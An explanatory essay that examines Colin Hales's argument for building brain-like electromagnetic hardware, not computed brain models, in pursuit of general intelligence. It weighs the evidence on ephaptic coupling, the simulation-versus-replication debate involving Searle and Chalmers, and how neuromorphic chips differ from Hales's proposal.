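# Colin Hales's case for building brain-like electromagnetic hardware instead of computing models of the brain

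## What does Colin Hales propose, and what do the brain's electromagnetic fields do?

Colin Hales is an electrical engineer and neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne. He proposes building machines with general intelligence from chips that produce the same kind of electric and magnetic fields as brain cells, and letting those fields interact as they do in living tissue. Such a machine would run no program and contain no model of a brain. Almost all work on artificial intelligence (AI) relies on computers, which work out the consequences of a mathematical description. Hales regards computing a description of a brain as unproven, and as different from building a brain.

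Researchers pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) want to build a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. Hales stresses one part of that breadth, the ability to cope with what the machine has never met. Many who expect computers to achieve AGI accept computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitably programmed computer could think. Computationalism usually comes with substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Addition works that way, since an abacus and a pocket calculator both really add, despite being made of different materials. Hales objects that people assume the same is true of minds when nobody has shown that it is.

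In *Can computers ever be conscious?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Diamond Mind, Hales told Hunt that he had a passion for machine intelligence before he studied the brain, and that his doctorate in electrical engineering was on how nerve cells produce their fields. He studied those fields by computing them. He published a paper in 2011 on whether a computer could do a scientist's job, an essay in 2012 and a book in 2014. That year he also published a long paper on the origins of the brain's endogenous electromagnetic field, the field that brain cells produce. A preprint describing his chip appeared in 2020. In 2022, he and Marissa Ericson, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, published *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, the fullest statement of the physics behind the programme.

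### How a nerve cell makes a field

A nerve cell is a bag of salty water sitting in more salty water, and the wall of the bag is a fatty membrane about 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick. The cell pumps charged atoms, or ions, across this membrane until the inside sits about 70 millivolts below the outside. That sounds like very little. But the strength of an electric field is voltage divided by distance, and the distance here is tiny:

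0.07 volts ÷ 0.000000005 metres = 14,000,000 volts per metre.

Hales rounds this to 10 million volts per metre, and notes that air breaks down and sparks at around 3 million. He says water prevents a spark in the brain, but this is wrong because salty water conducts electricity and the membrane is the insulator.

The membrane also has pores called ion channels. When a channel opens, the field pulls ions through a gap a few atoms wide. Hales estimates that each crossing takes roughly a microsecond and that the current is about 10,000 times denser inside the pore than in the fluid on either side. Maxwell's equations, which relate electric and magnetic fields to their sources, describe those sources as densities of charge and current. A patch of membrane where thousands of channels open together is therefore a concentrated source of field.

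That field shifts the voltage at neighbouring channels along the membrane. Those channels open in turn, and a spike, or action potential, travels down the length of the cell. The field also spreads sideways through the surrounding tissue. Ephaptic coupling is the influence of one nerve cell on another through this field, rather than through a synapse, the junction where cells ordinarily pass chemical signals.

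Fields from different cells add as vectors, so two equal fields combine to twice the strength if they point the same way and cancel if they point opposite ways. The fields of randomly oriented cells mostly cancel. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and in much of the cortex, the large pyramidal cells are lined up in parallel, so their fields can build up. When the combined field reaches another cell, it slightly changes the voltage across that cell's membrane. Depending on how the cell is oriented in the field, this either reduces the voltage near the place where spikes begin, which moves the cell towards firing, or increases it, which moves the cell away from firing.

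*Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* collects measurements of the summed field in the hippocampus of behaving animals. The field is 2 to 4 volts per metre during the theta rhythm, about 0.5 during the faster gamma rhythm, and 8 to 14 during the brief bursts called sharp waves. Even the strongest of these is a million times weaker than the field inside the membrane. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, estimated that the disturbance from one firing neuron extends about 80 micrometres and reaches at most some 200 neighbours. McFadden is sympathetic to field theories and has his own, in which the brain's field is the seat of consciousness.

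The million-to-one ratio slightly understates Hales's case. Conducting fluid cannot sustain much of a field, so the voltage an outside field creates concentrates across the insulating membrane. In the experiments on single neurons described below, applied fields of up to about 23 volts per metre moved the membrane voltage by roughly 0.3 millivolts. Across 5 nanometres that is a change of 60,000 volts per metre, thousands of times the field outside. But 0.3 millivolts is less than half a percent of the 70 millivolts already across the membrane, and a resting cell typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. From these numbers one would predict that the brain's own fields seldom make a resting cell fire but can trigger one that is already close to firing.

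Hales thinks neuroscience lost sight of the brain's electromagnetic fields in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the membrane as an electrical circuit of capacitors, resistors and batteries. He greatly admires their work but regrets this effect. His complaint is only partly fair. The voltage in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations is the membrane's electric field added up across the membrane's thickness, so the circuit model still summarises the field's lengthwise effect. Ordinary network models do leave out the field's sideways effect on neighbouring neurons, and experiments are needed to find out whether that matters.

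### Evidence for ephaptic coupling

The idea is old, and for a long time it had a poor reputation. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, trace the term "ephaptic" to Angelique Arvanitaki, who in 1942 described how activity in one giant axon could affect an axon lying against it. In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues put gold foil and metal pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, expecting the metal to short-circuit any field that mattered. The monkeys still saw normally, and Lashley concluded that such fields were unimportant. Hunt and MacIver reply that he misjudged the geometry, because the relevant fields permeate the whole tissue and a few strips of metal would not have abolished them. Their objection is a reason to set the experiment aside, but it isn't evidence that the fields matter.

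Better evidence came from Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues, 2019) describes slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus kept alive in a dish. The waves resembled those of deep sleep, occurred less than once per second and travelled along the slices at about 0.1 metres per second. They continued at the same speed when the researchers blocked the chemical synapses, and also when they blocked gap junctions, the tiny tubes that connect some cells directly. An applied field no stronger than the tissue's own could alter or stop the waves.

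Then the group cut the slice in two. Hunt and Jones (2023) report in *Fields or firings?* that the wave crossed the cut and continued at the same speed, but stopped crossing once the group widened the gap to 400 micrometres. No synapse or gap junction bridges a cut, and ions would drift across far too slowly to explain this. The *Journal of Physiology* required the laboratory to repeat the work before publishing it. In a later experiment, described in *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, a laser triggered faster oscillations, from 5 to 50 cycles per second, in six slices. These also crossed a complete cut, at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second.

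The cut is a good control, since it is hard to see what other than a field could cross it. It shows that a field can carry activity forward in a thin slice of densely layered tissue isolated from the rest of the brain. But Durand's group itself has warned, in connection with a companion study, that the cortex is less neatly layered and that waves there probably spread mainly through synapses, at least over long distances.

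The other experiment that Hunt and Hales discuss in the podcast comes from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Lee, Kozalakis and colleagues studied one neuron at a time in *Cell class-specific electric field entrainment of neural activity* (2023). They took slices of mouse cortex and hippocampus, and of human cortex removed during surgery, and placed a stimulating electrode 50 micrometres from a cell's body. Drugs blocked the synapses so that neighbouring cells could not send it signals. The researchers injected a steady current to make the neuron fire, switched on a weak oscillating field at 8, 30 or 140 cycles per second, and recorded when in each cycle the cell spiked.

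Turning the field on made spikes bunch at a preferred point in its cycle instead of falling anywhere. In mice, pyramidal cells followed both slow and fast fields, while the inhibitory cells followed mostly fast ones. The bunching was clear even at 1 to 2 volts per metre, well within the range of the brain's own rhythms. But the field never made a cell fire without the injected current, and it affected the timing of spikes without changing how often a cell fired at any strength. This is expected from the arithmetic of the membrane, and Lee and colleagues likewise conclude that endogenous fields are rarely strong enough to trigger a spike by themselves, though they can adjust the timing of spikes that synapses are already driving.

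The field in this study came from an electrode, so the results show how cells respond to a field of natural strength, but not what the brain's own fields do. Lee and colleagues also built computer models of individual cells, applied a simulated field to them, and got the same pattern of entrainment. Modellers can therefore include ephaptic coupling, the sideways influence that network models usually omit. This means that ephaptic coupling supports Hales's case against models that ignore it, but not against computed models in general.

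Christof Koch's views seem to have changed less than Hunt suggests. Koch, a prominent consciousness researcher, is one of the paper's senior figures. When Hunt interviewed him in 2020, he doubted both the statistics and the effect size of Durand's results. On the podcast, Hunt says Koch has since changed his mind "very dramatically", and Hales says he is relieved. But in the 2020 interview, which Hunt and Jones quote at length, Koch had already cited evidence from his own group that fields can entrain spikes in a dish. He doubted that the brain makes any use of this. He compared it to heart sounds, which a doctor can use to diagnose a heart, though there is no evidence that the body uses them for anything. The newer paper goes further, suggesting in its discussion section that fields might explain why some cortical cells coordinate within milliseconds, faster than local synapses seem to allow.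 The experiments did not test this.

### Does it matter for thinking?

Ephaptic coupling clearly has a function in a few places. Hunt and Jones describe smell receptors in fruit flies that share a sensory hair and inhibit each other with no synapse between them, which seems to help the fly sort out mixed odours. In the mouse cerebellum, a region that fine-tunes movement, the current from a single incoming fibre can make more than a hundred nearby Purkinje cells pause firing for several milliseconds. In both cases, the way the cells are packed together makes the coupling unusually strong.

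The evidence that these fields affect cognition is weaker. Pinotsis and Miller (2023) made the most direct attempt to test this in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*. They analysed recordings from two frontal areas, taken while the subject held a location in mind during the delay in a spatial memory task. They fitted two versions of the same mathematical model to the data, one with ephaptic effects and one without, and compared the fits. They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. Hunt and MacIver overstate the result when they describe it as demonstrating that the fields have a causal role in memory. A model with a field term could fit better because the field drives the neurons, or because the field summarises the activity of thousands of unrecorded neurons. The study did not test whether memory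 failed when the field was switched off.

Hunt and Jones point out that applying electric or magnetic fields from outside the brain changes what people experience, which they think would be odd if the brain's own fields did nothing. This argument has some force when the stimulation is weak. Hunt and MacIver report behavioural effects from direct-current stimulation at 0.4 to 0.8 volts per metre, no stronger than natural fields. But these results show only that neurons are sensitive to fields, which the slice experiments had already shown. They don't answer Koch's question of whether the brain uses its fields. The decisive experiment would cancel the brain's own field in an awake animal, leave the synapses and the drive from other cells intact, and look for a deficit. This would be very hard, because the currents that produce the field also produce the spikes.

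The effect of the brain's electromagnetic fields on neurons is real. It is small for any single cell, but it can organise the timing of many cells at once. Its importance for thought is an open question. That is a respectable position for a research programme, but rather weaker than the podcast's tone suggests.

### Five thousand times faster, 125 billion times denser

Hunt says on the podcast that field effects travel 5,000 times faster than neural firing. He cubes that figure, "to get the volume of the information density", and concludes that the field contains 125 billion times more information than the spikes. These two numbers make the case for fields sound overwhelming. Hunt had published the same calculation earlier, in Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*. Hales did not originate either number, but he answered "absolutely" when Hunt asked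 whether the field was surely the place to look for consciousness.

The first number has a traceable source. Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, takes a field speed of 47 to 57 kilometres per second from a modelling study by Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, and sets it against 10 to 100 metres per second for spikes. Dividing 50,000 by 10 gives 5,000. Dividing it by 100 gives 500, so the headline ratio depends on picking the slow end of the range. The field speed is itself a slippery quantity. Hunt derives it from the formula

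v = √(2ω / μσ),

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation (in radians per second), μ the magnetic permeability of the tissue and σ its conductivity. The speed therefore rises and falls with frequency: at one cycle per second the formula gives around 6 kilometres per second. Hales, in the same conversation, says that the influence travels at or near the speed of light, which is 6,000 times faster than Hunt's figure.

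Which estimate is right matters little in practice, because on any of them the field crosses the brain in a few hundredths of a millisecond or less, and the receiving cell takes far longer to respond. Chiang and colleagues' wave is the best available evidence for activity that spreads by fields alone, and it moved at 0.1 metres per second, a hundredth of the lowest speed in Hunt's range for spikes. It was slow because each group of cells had to charge up and fire before it could activate the next.

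The second number, 125 billion, is a mistake. It is 5,000 cubed, but cubing a ratio of speeds does not turn it into a measure of information density. Information density means the number of distinguishable states in a given volume. To estimate it, one would need to know how many points in the field can vary independently, how finely their values can differ before noise hides the difference, and how often they change. None of these can be worked out from the speed at which signals travel.

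Hales makes a better argument elsewhere in the interview. He says that the field has structure from the scale of a membrane up to the whole brain, and that reducing it to a list of spike times discards nearly all of that structure. This is true, but a list of spike times also omits the position of every water molecule in the brain. Detail counts as information *for the brain* only if something in the brain responds to it, and the experiments so far show cells responding to the field by shifting the timing of their spikes.

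### Everything is electromagnetic, computers included

In their 2022 paper, Hales and Ericson make a more fundamental argument. They start from the search for "correlates" of consciousness, the kinds of brain activity that accompany a first-person perspective, or what it is like to be someone. Theorists have proposed many, including synchronised firing, integrated information and the broadcasting of signals across the cortex. Hales and Ericson claim that all of these are electromagnetic correlates under other names. Physics recognises four fundamental forces. Two of them hardly reach beyond the atomic nucleus, and gravity is far too weak to affect how brain tissue works. That leaves electromagnetism, which holds atoms together, binds them into molecules and drives ions across membranes. Hales and Ericson conclude that whatever produces consciousness in a brain must be some part of its electromagnetic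 activity.

The physics is hard to fault, but little follows from it. Hales and Ericson acknowledge that a car, a computer and a pile of dirt are electromagnetic objects in just the same sense. If being made of fields were enough, a data centre would qualify as readily as a cortex. If it is not enough, the explanation lies in whatever distinguishes one arrangement of fields from another. Every force between the gears of a wind-up clock is electromagnetic at bottom, but the clock keeps time because of its gear ratios and the swing of its balance wheel. A quartz clock has different parts and keeps time as well or better, so knowing what a clock is made of does not tell us whether it could have been made of something else.

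Hales therefore needs a second claim, that the particular organisation of the brain's fields has effects that intelligence or consciousness requires. This claim would separate his hardware from a computer. The fields in a processor follow the layout of its wiring, whatever program it is running, and they look nothing like the fields of a cortex even when the program models one. If the brain's arrangement is indispensable, a computer lacks something essential that a chip reproducing the arrangement would have. But the argument from the four forces does not support this claim, since it would hold equally well if the arrangement were irrelevant. The support has to come from evidence about what the fields do, which at present means evidence of ephaptic coupling.

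The 2022 paper is about consciousness, whereas Hales wants to build intelligence. Koch and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory, hold that the two can occur separately, so a machine might reach human-level intelligence with no experience at all. Hales told Hunt that he expects this to prove "rubbish", and that a machine without a first-person perspective will show a permanent deficit in its behaviour. His argument depends on this, because if intelligence doesn't require consciousness, even a complete proof that consciousness depends on brain-like fields would not rule out intelligence produced by computation.

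Hales and Ericson acknowledge that they cannot explain why any field should come with a first-person perspective. They also note that nobody has built an inorganic device whose fields are structured like those around a nerve cell. Without one, they say, neuroscientists can study the brain's fields only in tissue, where cells and fields always occur together, or in computer models.

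## Does the fact that a simulated flame does not burn show that a computed brain would not think?

Hales's simplest argument against relying on computer models uses almost no neuroscience. In *The modern phlogiston*, an essay for the website The Conversation, Hales (2012) points out that a computer calculating the physics of a fire does not burst into flames. Similarly, a trainee pilot can fly from Melbourne to London in a simulator and still be in Melbourne afterwards, or stall a simulated jetliner over a shopping mall without hurting anyone. Making the model more accurate would not change these outcomes.

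Hales then imagines engineers who want to reach London and respond to each failure by building another flight simulator. They do this for 60 years without noticing that the physics of flight is missing. He thinks AI researchers have been doing the same since the 1950s by expecting a computed model of a natural thing to be indistinguishable from the thing itself, an expectation he calls "without precedent in science".

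Hales also uses fire and flight to argue that building can come before theory. People cooked over fires long before anyone had a theory of combustion, and the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics of flight. Hales likewise wants to build artificial brain tissue first and learn the theory from how it fails. This is a fair answer to critics who say that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it. But the Wrights could put a wing shape in a wind tunnel and measure its lift, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure thinking.

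The essay takes its title from phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. In the late 1700s Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning is oxidation and that phlogiston does not exist, though its supporters gave it up slowly. Hales sees the belief in thinking computers as a modern phlogiston. The comparison does little to support his view, because anyone who disagrees with an orthodoxy can compare themselves to Lavoisier. It also fits awkwardly, because phlogiston was a special ingredient that things supposedly needed to burn, and Hales is the one who thinks a special ingredient may be necessary for thought. He is more convincing when he says he would rather settle the matter by experiment, as Lavoisier did.

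### Nature, replication and computed model

In mid-2019, on a mailing list for people interested in AGI, Hales turned these analogies into a general scheme. He sorted scientific work on a natural phenomenon into three columns, with the phenomenon itself in the middle. The left column is for what his 2020 preprint, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience*, calls physics replication, in which the essential physical process takes place in an artificial thing. The right column is for the computed model, which is a theory plus the work of calculating its consequences. People did that work by hand for centuries, and Hales mentions that his Aunt Pat's job title was "computer".

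| | Nature | Physics replication | Computed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | A bird's wing | The Wrights' wood and canvas wings | Equations of lift, solved by hand or machine |
| Fire | A natural fire | A burner or furnace | A combustion simulator |
| Higgs boson | Natural bosons, very hard to find | Bosons made in the collider at CERN | Calculations from the standard model of particle physics |
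| Gravitational waves | Waves from colliding black holes | None | Calculations from general relativity |
| Brain | A living brain | Nothing inorganic | Models of nerve cells and networks |

Hales's best example is the Higgs boson. The standard model predicted the particle, but further calculation with the model could not have shown that the particle exists, so physicists had to make some Higgs bosons.

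Hales sees a gap in the brain's row, because neuroscientists have brains and models of them but no inorganic replica. In one of the 2019 posts, he wrote that every other row has an "essential physics" on which the phenomenon depends, so the brain would have to be very special to be the only one without it. By late 2024 he was calling the three columns nature, replicant and simulant. He explained on the social network Bluesky that a replicant need not be a duplicate, but it has to burn, fly or digest, and it fails if the essential physics is missing.

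The lack of a replica is less unusual than Hales suggests. He uses gravitational waves as an example, and remarks that replicating them would mean engineering two black holes and firing them at each other. Physicists detect natural waves instead, and nobody thinks their science is defective for lacking a replica. The lack matters in the brain's case because many people expect a computed model to do what a replica would do, which nobody expects of a computed gravitational wave.

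### The argument in steps

Put together, the analogies and the scheme give the following argument.

1. Outside the study of the brain, no computed model of a natural phenomenon has ever been an instance of that phenomenon.
2. This is because each phenomenon depends on some essential physics, which a computer running the model does not have.
3. A computer running a model of a brain has the physics of a computer, not the physics of a brain.
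4. So a computed brain will not think, unless brains are an exception.
5. Nobody has shown that brains are an exception.
6. So nobody is entitled to assume that a computed brain will think.

Hales objects to taking for granted that a computed model of a brain would be equivalent to the brain. It does not follow that a computed brain would fail to think, and Hales is not always clear about the difference. In the 2012 essay he says that AGI developers "profoundly confuse the map with the territory", which sounds like a claim that a computed brain would not think. He was more careful on the mailing list, where he wrote that he had never called replication the only way and that a computed model might turn out to be equivalent to a brain. He even said that the brain is "100% computation", while denying that it is a computer.

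Premise 1 generalises from fires, wings, hearts and stomachs. We recognise all of these by a physical effect, so they tell us little about things we recognise in some other way. Aunt Pat's case is awkward for Hales because the electronic machines that took over her job produced real sums that engineers could use. Those machines did something her brain had done, using entirely different physics.

Hales could reply that arithmetic is a human abstraction and so belongs in the right-hand column. But a woman doing long division is as much a natural event as a bird flying. If her arithmetic is an exception to the pattern, the rest of her thinking might be too.

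### Heat, lift and sums

The main objection to the analogy is that heat and lift are physical products, which a computer model only describes with numbers, but when the product is an answer or a decision, a computer that produces it has produced the real thing. One of Hales's correspondents on the mailing list compared intelligence to a story such as *Moby-Dick*, which is the same in a printed book or an audiobook, although ink and sound waves have no physics in common.

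Hales's own example of a flight to London illustrates the difference. The simulator stays in Melbourne because it has no wings. But an autopilot is a computer too, and in a real aircraft it helps take the passengers to London. A wing has to produce physical lift, whereas a pilot decides where to point the aircraft, which a computer can also do. The answer therefore depends on whether thinking is more like what the wing does or what the pilot does.

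The philosopher John Searle would reject this way of putting it. He used the same analogy in 1980, more than thirty years before Hales, when he wrote that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

Searle's main argument was the Chinese room, which he restated for a wider audience in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book for matching them. By following the rules, he produces answers that people outside can't distinguish from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He applies this even to arithmetic, since a calculator can display the right answer without thinking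 about numbers.

That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help Hales much. The man in the room answers perfectly, so whatever he lacks doesn't affect his answers. Hales, however, predicts that a computed brain's deficiency will affect its behaviour, above all when the machine encounters something new. The Chinese room gives us no reason to expect that. Searle does leave room for a project like Hales's, since he considers it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking machine from something other than biological tissue. But he also warns in the same article that "arguments from analogy are notoriously weak", because one must first show that the two cases are alike. He was criticising somebody else's analogy, but the warning applies equally to analogies with storms and flames.

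### Which properties survive a change of material?

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) offers a way to tell when a simulation is the real thing. He starts from a system's causal topology, which is the pattern of influences among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. A property is an *organisational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include stretching the system, moving it, or replacing a small part with another that does the same local job.

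Most properties fail this test. An aircraft on the ground keeps the pattern among its parts but is no longer flying. If we gradually replace a stomach's parts with metal ones that influence one another in the same pattern, at some point it stops breaking down food. A hurricane needs wind as well as the right pattern. Chalmers therefore agrees with Hales and Searle about everything in their analogies except the mind, which he thinks is an organisational invariant.

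He also explains how a computer could share a brain's causal pattern when a program is only a list of instructions. Suppose a computation has rules of the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′),

meaning that state S with input I leads to state S′ and output O′. A physical system implements the computation if we can match its physical states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones so that, for every rule, being in a state matched to S and receiving an input matched to I reliably *causes* a state matched to S′ and an output matched to O′. For something as complex as a brain, S is a long list of components, and each has to correspond to a separate part of the machine. These requirements are strict. Searle had suggested that his wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation, but a wall does not have thousands of parts that would respond correctly to every possible input. A computer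 running a detailed model of a brain does contain a real pattern of causes that matches the brain's. Any organisational invariant of the brain would then be present in the computer, and not merely described there.

Chalmers argues that learning, perception and belief are organisational invariants, because having them just is having states that play the right causal roles. His argument would cover coping with the unfamiliar, the ability Hales cares about most.

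Conscious experience is a harder case, which Chalmers addresses by imagining a silicon brain with the same organisation as yours but different experiences. Surgeons could convert your brain into the silicon one a few neurons at a time. At some point, two versions of you would differ in less than a tenth of the brain and yet have different experiences. They could then install the silicon version of that part beside the living version, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn your experience of red into one of blue. But the causal pattern would not change, so you would carry on as before and never remark on the difference. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience would not change.

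Hales complained on the mailing list that thought experiments like this replace neurons with silicon *models* of neurons. He has a point, because neurons influence their neighbours through electric fields as well as spikes, and a chip that passed on only spikes would not reproduce all of those effects. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta similarly argues, in a passage discussed in the philosophy of science paper *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, that a perfect stand-in for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate.

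Chalmers can accept this and require the chip to produce the field as well. But once the neighbouring neurons are also chips, a wire carrying the same values could replace the field and preserve the causal pattern, and Chalmers explicitly allows one kind of link to replace another. Fields vary continuously, but this matters little because a computer can approximate them as closely as necessary, and noise in the brain already obscures the finest detail. Ephaptic coupling therefore adds connections to the causal pattern without showing that they have to be electromagnetic.

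None of this proves that a computed brain would be conscious. Someone who thinks that experience is more than a causal role can accept that you would not notice the switch and still hold that your experience had changed. But that change would then have no effect on behaviour, and Hales's argument needs it to have one.

### What a model might leave behind

In 2022, Hales and Ericson conceded part of the objection by accepting that brains differ from kidneys and fires. We can describe a kidney as processing information, but a model of that processing does not purify blood, just as a model of a fire gives no heat. A model of a brain does the same information processing that apparently goes on in the tissue, so it seems to do everything the brain does. They say this relationship between a model and nature is unique to neuroscience. This partly explains why AGI researchers expect a computed brain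 to think, although nobody expects a computed fire to burn.

Hales and Ericson argue that the problem arises before anyone writes the model, when someone has to decide which of the tissue's activities count as information processing. The processing is then "mentally excised from the tissue", and the model omits whatever the modeller failed to recognise. They suggest that the brain's equivalent of heat or purified blood is the first-person perspective, together with any role it plays in the brain. A modeller might never discover the omission, because checking a model's predictions against recordings tests only the quantities that the model predicts.

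This is a good warning, and it applies to network models that omit ephaptic coupling. But modellers can add what others have left out, as Lee and colleagues did in their models of single neurons.

For the loss to be permanent, the tissue must contain something that no model could include. If the brain's field changes what a person does, it must do so by affecting neurons, and a model that includes those effects should change its behaviour in the same way. If the field has no effect on neurons, a computed brain might lack experience but would behave normally, without the behavioural deficit Hales predicts. He therefore needs an effect on neurons that no computer can calculate. He has not identified one, and his own work suggests that the fields can be computed. He studied the brain's fields by computing them, and he and Ericson propose to design their chip by solving Maxwell's equations. Such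 calculations might be far too slow for a whole brain, but that would be a practical limit on computing speed.

### Lift or feathers?

Matt Mahoney, another member of the mailing list, thought Hales had misclassified the computer. People developed burners and aircraft without simulating anything, he wrote, so the proper comparison is between a natural phenomenon and the machine that does its job, such as a bird and an aircraft, or a brain and a computer. He added that electric heaters and hot-air balloons work even though they resemble nothing in nature. Mahoney saw AGI as an engineering effort to build machines that can do what people do. On this view, engineers study brains because brains are already intelligent, just as aircraft designers studied birds because birds could already fly.

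Hales answered with the example of the Wright brothers, who tested wood and canvas shapes in a wind tunnel until they had reproduced the physics of lift. They left out the bird's feathers and its method of propulsion. He argued that a machine can omit much of nature if it keeps the essential physics, but that computers keep none of the brain's essential physics.

This is a good account of what the Wrights did, but it does not address the balloon. A balloon rises because it is lighter than the air it displaces, and a bird does not stay up that way. If the aim is to get off the ground, the bird's physics is one of several ways to do it. Hales can insist that a balloon does not fly as a bird does, but then he has changed the aim from intelligence to intelligence produced the way the brain produces it.

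A deeper difficulty is that the analogy with the Wright brothers, who kept the lift of birds and dropped the feathers, doesn't show which feature of the brain corresponds to lift. It fits three different views equally well. Hales thinks the brain's electromagnetic fields are the lift. Chalmers would say that the lift is the causal pattern, and that the fields are one means of producing it. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, shares Hales's doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, being alive is the lift, and Hales's inorganic chip would lack it just as a computer does.

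*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* defines a simulation as something that shares only a mathematical structure with its target. A duplicate must also have the measurable properties that the model's variables stand for, and the causal processes that the model's rules describe. One of its examples is a forest fire modelled on a grid, where 0 is bare ground, 1 is a tree and 2 is a burning tree. At each step a burning tree becomes bare ground, and any tree next to it catches fire. The same numbers could represent the spread of an infection, and nothing in the computer is hot, so the grid only simulates a fire.

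Hales would agree so far. But on this account, whether something is a duplicate always depends on a model of what matters in the target. A total artificial heart counts as a duplicate although it is not a natural heart. If the right model of thinking includes electric fields as essential variables, a computer cannot duplicate thinking, but Hales's chip might. If the fields are incidental, having them gives the chip no advantage. The paper treats choosing the relevant causal powers as an empirical task, so we cannot choose them by comparing thinking with fire or flight.

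The analogy shows that an accurate model of something is not necessarily an instance of it. Anyone who says that a computed brain would think therefore needs evidence that brains differ from fires in the relevant way. Hales, in turn, needs to show that a machine without brain-like fields could not do something that brains do. He accepted as much on the mailing list when someone asked whether the brain's physics would still matter if a computer matched the brain in full. He said it would then be fair to call the natural physics irrelevant, but that no computer had come close.

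## Why does Hales call neuromorphic chips computers, and what would he build instead?

Engineers already make neuromorphic chips, whose circuits follow a model of nerve cells, usually to save energy or time. In *Neuromorphic Chips*, a thread on the Extropy-Chat mailing list, Stuart LaForge (2022) asked Hales whether these weren't exactly what his paper with Ericson had called for. Hales (2022) replied that they are a fast, low-energy way of running a model, and that "None of the brain's signalling physics is involved."

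### From membrane to circuit

Many neuromorphic designs start from Hodgkin and Huxley's circuit, or a simplified version of it. In their equation, the voltage V across the membrane changes according to

C dV/dt = I − g_Na(V − E_Na) − g_K(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from elsewhere. Each g measures how easily one kind of ion (sodium, potassium, or the rest) crosses the membrane, and each E is the voltage at which that flow stops. The sodium and potassium terms depend on V, which produces the spike. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, then the slower potassium channels bring it back down.

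A digital neuromorphic chip calculates V step by step. SpiNNaker2, one such system, has up to 10 million artificial neurons, about as many neurons as a zebrafish has. An analogue chip has a physical capacitor, which transistors charge and discharge so that its voltage follows the equation. Mahowald and Douglas built such a silicon neuron in 1991, and it responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* shows the two recordings with a scale mark of 1 volt for the silicon neuron and 100 millivolts for the living cell, so the artificial spikes were roughly ten times as big as the cell's. Designers can also change the speed. A chip from Heidelberg, pictured in Ravindran's *Building a Silicon Brain*, has 384 neurons and runs about 100,000 times faster than the brain.

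These discrepancies are acceptable because the voltage on the capacitor only has to stand for the voltage on a membrane. This is why Hales classes the chips as computers. Hales and Ericson count both digital and analogue hardware as general-purpose computers, on the grounds that neither has a "fixed relationship" between its own electromagnetic physics and the brain's. The term "general-purpose" is misleading here, because engineers use it for computers that can run any program, and Mahowald and Douglas's circuit could not run programs. Hales uses it for any device that runs an abstract model, whether in software or in circuitry.

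Hales objects that matching a neuron's voltages does not reproduce the process that made them. In living tissue, those voltages are readings of the field that the ions create. A neuromorphic designer builds a circuit that gives the same readings. Similarly, hospitals train staff with boxes that produce a perfect electrocardiogram without containing a heart.

This is right, but for some purposes the readings are enough. Northwestern University's *Printed Neurons Communicate With Living Brain Cells* describes flexible printed devices whose electrical signals were realistic enough to activate living cells in slices of mouse brain. Evidently a living neuron can respond to a suitable signal that didn't come from a membrane. The experiment does not show that the printed devices could do everything a neuron does for its neighbours, including its sideways effect on them through the field.

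### Do some chips already use the brain's physics?

Hales's "none" is too strong even for the early neuromorphic chips. Carver Mead, who pioneered them at Caltech in the late 1980s, imitated the flow of ions through a membrane with the flow of electrons through a transistor. Stanford University's *Our Technology*, which describes a later family of silicon neurons, says that this worked because the same physical forces act in both. In each case a voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier, and random thermal motion determines how many particles get over it. The fraction of ion channels open at a given voltage follows an S-shaped curve,

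fraction open = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V − V½)/s)),

where V½ is the voltage at which half are open and s sets how abruptly they open. The Stanford engineers needed only eight transistors to reproduce this curve, along with the bell-shaped curve for how long the channels take to respond. By adjusting a few control voltages, they could make the same circuit behave like many different kinds of channel.

The Stanford chip's neurons resemble the brain's internally, but they communicate differently. When one spikes, the chip sends out that neuron's address, a memory table gives the addresses of its targets, and the chip triggers a response in each of them. One circuit serves all of a neuron's incoming synapses. The system can make a million connections among a thousand neurons this way, and engineers can rewire it by overwriting the table. Nothing in the brain works like that, and the chip's neurons make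 no use of each other's fields. So Hales is largely right about how these neurons communicate, though he is wrong that their physics has nothing in common with the brain's.

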